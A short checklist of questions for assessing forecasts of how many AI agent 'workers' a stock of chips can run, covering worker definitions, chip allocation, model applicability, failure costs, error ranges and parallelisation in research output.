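- **What is one worker?** It could be a running copy, eight hours of an agent's time or a finished day of human work. Check also whether the total is a number of workers running at once or a number of worker-years.
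- **What else do the chips have to do?** Look for the share that goes to customers, training and experiments. If the estimate doesn't mention one, it probably assumes that every chip runs workers.
- **Which model do the token and computing figures describe?** Figures from a model that can't do the whole job may not apply to one that can.
- **Who pays for failures?** Failed attempts use tokens, and people may have to check the successful ones.
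- **What does the error range include?** Many published ranges vary only one input. See whether the forecaster combined the others, and whether the central figure is a median or an average.
- **Does the headcount become research output?** If so, look for the parallelisation exponent. An estimate without one usually assumes that a million workers achieve 1,000 times as much as 1,000 workers.
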